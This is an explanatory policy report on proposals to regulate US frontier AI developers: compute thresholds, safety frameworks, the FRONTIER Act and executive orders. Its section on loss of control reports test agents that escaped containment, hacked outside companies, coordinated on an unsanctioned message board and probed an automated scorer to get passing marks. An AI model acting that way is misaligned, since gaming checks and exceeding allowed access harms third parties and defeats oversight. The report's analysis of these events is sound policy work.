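# Regulating frontier AI developers in the United States after 2025: the proposals and why they have stalled

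## Who are the frontier developers, and how can Washington make rules for them?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As of early December 2026, no federal statute in the United States sets safety duties for them. State laws cover some of what they do, several developers have entered voluntary arrangements with the Trump administration, and federal agencies can sometimes regulate them using older powers that Congress granted for other purposes. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would go further, but none has passed.

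Few companies develop frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades the safety practices of nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one is French (Mistral). Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have also published safety policies for advanced models, but whether they legally count as frontier developers depends on how the law defines the term.

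### The compute threshold

Most laws and bills draw that line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for ability. A line based on ability itself would move with every release, and a company could not know which side of it a model would fall on until the model existed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, counts a system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and it tracks ability reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes the link between training compute and scores on standard tests. A high threshold also exempts nearly everyone else, because only a few companies can manage a training run of that size, and they do so once or twice a year, according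 to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, and California adopted it in its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties from 10²⁵, a tenth as much. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that also uses 10²⁶. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training exceeded that threshold, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one or begun to.

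A rule of thumb gives the compute for a typical language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in the text it learns from. The 6 is roughly how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10¹³), training takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold.

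With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, just under the American threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) could push it over, because California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count that computing too. About 4 × 10²⁴ more operations would be enough. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate and puts the model above the European threshold but well below the American one.

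Outsiders often lack these inputs because many developers no longer publish them. Epoch AI then estimates the number of operations from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The legal threshold is in the middle of that range, and a regulator would need the developer's own records to settle such a case.

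Compute has well-known faults as a measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that it leaves out how a model is distributed and used, and that more efficient algorithms keep changing how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which doesn't count toward training compute. The report concludes that compute works best as an easy first filter for companies that may deserve a closer look, and *Beyond Training* (2026) largely agrees.

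The 10²⁶ threshold will also cover more models each year. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. That May, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with low and high cases of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold, though not lower it, and would apply the heavier duties only to companies above set levels of revenue and AI spending.

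### Safety frameworks and outside evaluations

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. California's statute (reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack) defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts only if the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

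Companies were writing safety policies for frontier AI before any American law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that tests AI models, dates the first to September 2023 and counts twelve by December 2025. In most of them, the developer names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and commits to particular protections if the model has it. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can meaningfully help people with only basic training make a known biological threat. OpenAI's policy is to hold back a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards even during development. All twelve policies included protections at release. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

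Companies write their own frameworks and can change them. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their stated danger thresholds, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because too little information is public and partly because no standard external audit exists. The frameworks also seldom set numerical limits on acceptable risk, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power.

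Outside evaluation is meant to fill some of that gap. In the most common form, a developer gives an independent team access to a model, often before release, to find out the worst it can do. The testers may ask it questions written by biologists and compare its answers with those of experts, measure how much further novices get on a task with its help than without it, or have it attack practice computer systems. A half-hearted attempt will make a dangerous model look safe. The team then reports what it found, and the developer decides what to do about it unless a law requires otherwise.

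Testing a model in this way reveals little about the company that developed it. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own framework, but not whether the framework was any good. For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would have a licensed outside body, called an independent verification organization (IVO), judge the quality of the framework itself.

### What can bind a private company

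A statute is the strongest tool Washington has. Congress passes it, the president usually signs it, and it binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. It can create new duties and set fines for violating them.

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, which fills them in by writing rules. The agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule, which binds companies much as the statute does. But an agency has only the power Congress gives it, and a court can throw out a rule that exceeds that power. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but would leave the minimum requirements for that framework to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write them.

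An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct agencies to study, buy, test or enforce, but it can impose a duty on a private company only where a statute already authorizes it. The next president can revoke it by signing another order.

The federal government can use older statutes to restrict frontier AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its public release. It did so through an export-control directive that cited national security, without using any AI safety law.

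Voluntary agreements are quick to make and can cover sensitive work, such as testing an unreleased model, that a company might resist if the government required it. But the government cannot fine a company for declining to sign one, and a company that has signed can usually withdraw.

### How a bill becomes law

A bill normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject. If the committee's leaders choose to take it up, members debate and amend it in a session called a markup, then vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. In the House, the majority party's leadership largely controls which bills reach the floor, where they need a simple majority to pass.

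Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where any senator can prolong debate and ending it takes 60 of 100 votes, even though the final vote needs only a majority. Republicans held 53 seats in the Congress that began in January 2025, so a bill on AI developers needed support from both parties unless no senator tried to block it. Sponsors sometimes attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorization, but ending debate on that bill also takes 60 votes.

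The Senate can pass uncontroversial measures quickly by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote but fails if even one senator objects.

Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president's opposition therefore affects a bill's prospects long before Congress sends it to him.

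A Congress lasts two years, and any bill it has not passed by the end expires and has to start again. The Congress elected in 2024 is now in its lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the swearing-in of the new Congress in January, when members who have lost or are retiring can still vote. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, it will need to be reintroduced.

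### Preemption, floors and ceilings

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace state rules on a subject, which is called preemption. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) lists how much preemption to allow among the main decisions ahead for lawmakers.

Congress can instead set a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so employers in a state with a higher minimum must pay the higher wage. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. Federal law on nutrition labels works this way, since it stops states from requiring labels that differ from the national one. Companies tend to like ceilings because they have one set of rules to follow, but a ceiling also prevents states from setting stronger rules where the federal standard is weak.

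Both words are now used to make political arguments about AI. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told Gizmodo that the two members' bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". How much a ceiling restricts states depends on its wording. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the later FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would leave them free to protect minors and apply their general laws. Congress could also preempt state law without setting a federal standard, which would leave neither level of government with rules on the subject.

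### Where federal policy stood in 2025

Before 2025, Washington had one binding requirement aimed at frontier developers, which came from Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023. Among other things, the order required developers to report the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to draw harmful behavior out of a model, for ["any model"](#) above the compute threshold.

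*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recounts that Biden's order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Biden could impose the reporting duty because the order drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The order had covered companies' plans for training as well as finished models, but no model known to exceed the threshold was released while it was in force. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI places above the threshold, came out in February 2025.

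The government's testing office survived in altered form. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passing as national security. He wanted the office to be the industry's main point of contact for testing and research.

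CAISI has continued to test models under agreements with developers. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

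## What is the case for constraining frontier developers, and what do opponents answer?

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and no federal statute sets out what the developer must do if the results are alarming. Supporters of regulation want Congress to change this. They argue that people could misuse the most capable models, that developers could lose control of them, that competition encourages developers to rush, and that outsiders can't judge the danger because developers hold most of the evidence. Opponents doubt parts of this case and think regulation would itself do harm, particularly by helping China catch up.

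### Misuse and the Mythos model

The argument from misuse is that a capable enough model gives dangerous skills to people who lack them, and that some of those people will use those skills. Anthropic supplied the best evidence for the first claim in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mythos found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

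A company has reasons to talk up its own product, so tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, carry more weight. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

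A month later AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 it also completed a second simulation that the April version had failed to complete. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, though it was unclear whether the jump would last.

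Opponents can reply that the same skills help defenders, and that Anthropic held back a dangerous model without any law requiring it to. Instead of putting Mythos on general release, Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers found them.

One company's restraint works only until someone else builds a similar model. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less interested in safety, and in June it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. The defensive reply is also weaker for biology, where nobody can release a fix overnight. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons,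 according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The public hears only about the attempts that a developer catches and chooses to disclose.

### Loss of control and the July 2026 incident

The second argument for constraint is that AI agents may take harmful actions that nobody asked for, and that developers can't reliably prevent this. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs or browsing the web. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

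Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score anyway. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their assignment, but still joined it.

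OpenAI said the AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". ABC News reported that some researchers object to calling the agents "rogue" because they were working toward a goal that people had set. On this view, OpenAI gave its agents broken tasks and isolated them badly, and it can fix both problems. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

This is a reasonable account of the cause, but it isn't very reassuring. People set the goals of every agent, but the trouble in July came from the means the agents chose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about a later group of agents with the same disregard for limits and much greater ability. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds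 of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack shows that OpenAI, a leading developer, failed to contain its own agents, though it doesn't test Amodei's forecast. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had escaped their control too, as Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, pointed out in an August letter to the three companies. Sanders (2026) called the OpenAI attack "a clear violation of federal law".

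The incident persuaded some members of Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited the attacks in a letter asking for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Why competition might make developers careless

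A developer that gets to market first wins customers and investors, while an accident could hurt people who have nothing to do with the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that hurrying earns a developer an extra $10 billion but adds a 5% chance of an accident that does $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is 0.05 × $500 billion = $25 billion. If lawsuits and lost business would make the developer pay a tenth of it, its own expected cost is only $2.5 billion. Hurrying is then profitable for the company, although the expected damage is two and a half times its gain. More generally, a developer has a financial reason to hurry whenever

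G > s × p × D

where G is its gain from speed, p the added chance of an accident, D the damage, and s the share of the damage that the developer would bear. Safety rules try to lower p, and liability tries to raise s. Even with perfect liability, a company can't pay out more than it owns, so s falls as the possible damage grows.

This calculation leaves out everyone else who benefits from faster development. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if he is right, a delay would also lead to deaths. Whether developers move too fast from society's point of view therefore depends on the public benefits as well as the risks.

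Developers may also want to slow down but be unable to do it alone. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signers wanted the government to make sure that slowing down would be possible later, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They said competitive pressure kept any lab from stepping back by itself. Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect.

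The companies' conduct partly supports this, since several have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28 over safety concerns. Amodei also believes competition can improve safety. In his experience, when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies take more interest in that practice.

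House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, concludes that the industry needs no help from the government. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A company that wants to act alone can do so, but one may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do, and an agreement among competitors to limit their progress could violate antitrust law.

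### The September 2026 warnings

Public warnings grew sharper in September. On the 9th, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who accused AI companies of racing toward a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) that could improve itself. The same day, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a lab employee who thought Anthropic was trying its best but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. Two days later, Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition".

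In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for slowing AI progress, but not for a stop to training models. He gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and AI's growing role in building its own successors, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He proposed that developers first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where antitrust law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

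Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly committed his company to the outside evaluators. He had said in July that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Neither statement committed a company to a slower pace. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still described a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

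According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested another approach in July, in which a standards body would evaluate new models before their general release.

Some critics accept the warning but distrust the people giving it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

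### What outsiders can't see

A developer can read its agents' records, rerun its tests and search its training data. Outsiders mostly depend on what it chooses to publish, and it has a commercial interest in looking safe. Even the METR investigation, which was unusually open, needed OpenAI's consent. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

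The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI extended it to six after the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps. OpenAI also gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But it acknowledges that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. Bank inspectors have less reason for this concern because they have a legal right of entry.

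Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything on the day the reports came out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require outsiders to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

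Opponents of new duties can point out that OpenAI did all this without a law, and that every outsider with access to a developer's secrets is another person who might leak them. A duty to publish may also reveal very little. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, supports disclosure rules but notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) therefore proposes letting a federal agency set minimum standards for what companies publish, and having auditors check whether the companies' precautions are adequate.

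### Building federal expertise before a crisis

Bullock also argues that the federal government should start learning how to regulate AI now, before anyone knows exactly which rules it will need. He reasons that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the country will probably need serious regulation. Only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to carry that out, and it can't acquire the necessary skill in days or months.

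Winter and Bullock (2026) explain in *Radical Optionality* that preparation takes years because the government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and design powers that are both lawful and flexible. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AISI receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart. He regards the sudden restriction of Fable 5 in June as an example of what happens without preparation, since officials had to improvise with powers that Congress never designed for AI.

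People who disagree about the danger can still agree on this, because it mostly costs public money and restricts companies very little. If progress in AI stalls, the government will have wasted some of that money. Winter and Bullock think the stakes are high enough to justify the spending even if there were a 95% chance of waste, although the same reasoning could justify almost any expense.

A more practical objection is that expertise is useful only if officials want to use it. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would do much of the work, has generally been skeptical about AI safety. He also understands why libertarians might see the plan as giving the government a tool and trusting it not to look for excuses to use it. Anyone who shares Amodei's worries about the next 6 to 12 months would object instead that an office that takes years to build would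 arrive too late, so some restrictions would have to come first.

### Would regulation help China overtake the United States?

Johnson opposes a moratorium on AI development because, he says, "we will lose our edge to China". If American companies stop and Chinese companies continue, the most dangerous models will still be developed, but under an autocratic government and with less American influence over their use. Winter and Bullock likewise doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the long-term chance of catastrophe, since research in authoritarian states would almost certainly continue.

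Amodei accepts much of this. In January he described China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also wants Washington to keep its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

How long the United States can delay without falling behind depends on the size of its lead, and public statements about that lead conflict. President Trump said in September that "we're leading by a lot". Axios reported in July that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap. Both could be right, because a country can have good models and still lack the chips to train many of them or to serve many users. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models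 would turn into military domination. He thinks manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

The kind of rule matters at least as much as the size of the lead. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents take staff time, but training can continue. California already requires the largest developers to publish a framework, so a similar federal duty would add little work. Audits and resident evaluators are more intrusive, but they can also work alongside training. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered for resident evaluators, so they presumably don't expect to lose the race as a result.

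Compulsory testing before release could delay a product by weeks or months. The developer would lose revenue and might lose customers to a foreign competitor. During the delay it could still train its next model and, unless the law also covered internal use, use the finished one in its own research. A slow or unpredictable licensing office would do more harm, because a company that can't tell when it may sell a model will find it harder to raise money for the next one.

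Limits on training or on the pace of progress would slow companies down by design. Amodei believes that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up the American lead. The United States would keep its lead only if the lead is longer than the delay or China slows down too. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do much with China, asking "Why would I want to do anything?" when the United States was ahead.

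The China argument is therefore a strong objection to a unilateral slowdown but a weak one to disclosure and auditing. The FRONTIER Act does not include the kind of moratorium that Johnson attacked. Some requirements could even protect the American lead. If China stole a model's weights, it would have the model without paying to train it, so requiring developers to guard weights better would make it harder for China to catch up.

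### Would regulation protect the largest companies?

Companies that already employ many lawyers and security staff can bear compliance costs more easily. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argued in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could manage a complicated process under plans to certify models, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics call this danger regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favor. Some of the same companies lobby for regulation, which adds to the concern.

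High thresholds remove much of this problem, and those in the FRONTIER Act would spare most startups. Thresholds help developers of open-weight models less. A developer can't recall a model that others have downloaded, or monitor how they use it, so a rule that requires control after release could amount to a ban on open models. Nvidia and other large technology companies urged policymakers in July not to ban such models.

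Amodei's plan for companies to agree on limits to progress raises a different worry about competition. Antitrust law exists partly to stop leading companies from agreeing to hold back, since buyers usually lose when they do. A safety exemption might be justified, but someone outside the companies would need to check that they weren't using it to keep prices high or rivals out.

### Is it too early for rules, and is existing law enough?

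Governments have often regulated new technology badly. Winter and Bullock, who want the government to prepare, give some of the best examples. Heavy regulation arguably made nuclear power too expensive, and they estimate that hundreds of thousands of people have died early from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping just before personal computers made most of the law obsolete. Such laws are hard to change once companies and agencies have organized around them.

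The same thing could happen with AI safety testing, because the field is still young. In April 2026, no model could complete AISI's second network simulation, but Mythos had done so by mid-May. A law that made this simulation the official test of a dangerous model would have been out of date within weeks. Amodei himself warned in January, in a passage quoted by the blogger Lockwood, that overly prescriptive legislation could become "safety theater". Companies would then spend time on required tests that didn't make anyone safer.

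This is a good argument against writing technical tests into a statute. It is less persuasive against collecting information, because officials who are unsure of the risks need more of it. Winter and Bullock therefore favor reporting duties, whistleblower protection and a better-staffed government over detailed safety requirements. They acknowledge that people who expect a catastrophe soon will find this too cautious.

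The Mercatus Center, a research group that generally favors free markets, advises the government to enforce existing laws better and not to put too much weight on any one risk without ample evidence. Trump has gone further and written that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. This argument has some merit, since fraud and hacking are still illegal when someone uses AI to commit them, and people can sue a company whose negligence injures them.

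But most of these laws apply after the damage is done. They can deter a developer that expects to be caught and can afford to pay, but they seldom require it to test a model or report the results to the government. Criminal law also usually depends on what a person intended, which makes it hard to apply when agents attack a company that nobody told them to attack. Export controls can stop a model before it does harm, as the Fable 5 case showed. Bullock objects that the affected company had no due process and that the legal authority was open to question.

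### Are the catastrophic scenarios believable?

Johnson calls the industry's fears of human extinction overstated, and Trump has called the whole issue a "hoax". A more careful skeptic would say that nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, that the worst forecasts depend on abilities that models may never have, and that the people making them stand to profit, because warning that a product might take over the internet makes it sound powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares when their leaders gave the September warnings, and critics had dismissed earlier warnings as a way to stir up excitement.

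Self-interest can't explain all of it. Coxon and Benton gave up jobs at one of the most successful AI companies, and AISI, which confirmed much of what Anthropic said about Mythos, doesn't sell models. Amodei has also changed his mind. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. But none of this gives a reliable probability of extinction, and sincere, informed people can still be wrong.

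Much of the case for regulation rests on smaller disasters. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year, so a single attack could reach California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe while adding only 0.2% to that total.

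## What has the Trump administration done about frontier developers?

When President Trump returned to office, his administration worried more about overregulating AI than about disasters of this kind. On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, he signed another that told agencies to find and undo any actions they had taken under Biden's that might hold back American leadership in AI. In May the Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule restricting exports of advanced chips and model weights, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) treats as the president's AI strategy. The White House plan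 called mainly for fewer rules, more data centers and more exports of American technology, though it also assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws.

The administration's approach changed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in early April and says it was working with officials on a new policy before the end of the month.

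### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on May 21, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to attend. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. On June 2 he signed a revised version in private. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two texts as nearly identical.

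The main change was how long the government would have to examine a new model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway", and that companies still had reason to fear that a voluntary system would later become compulsory.

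Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own computers. It gave officials 30 days to strengthen the defenses of military and civilian systems and to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would find software flaws together and distribute the fixes.

The order's section on frontier models applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines by their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, rather than by training compute as most bills do. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring that ability and to set the level at which a model is covered. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether each model is covered.

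Measuring ability directly avoids the main fault of a compute threshold, which can miss a small but dangerous model. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do badly on them. But it means a company can't tell whether its model is covered, so the order lets it ask the government during development. The order covers only models that are good at hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not count unless it could also hack well.

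The order asked officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for covered models. Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run important infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so they can repair their systems. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. For example, if a developer planned to release a model to trusted partners on September 30 and to the public on October 30, the government could have access from August 31, two months before the public.

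The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security share responsibility, with the Department of War acting through the NSA and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, only has to be consulted. Days after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. If so, the public lost one of its few independent sources of information about these models.

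Officials cannot use the order to block a release. One clause bars them from treating its frontier-model section as authority to require a license or permit to develop or release a model. Another clause, found in most executive orders, leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

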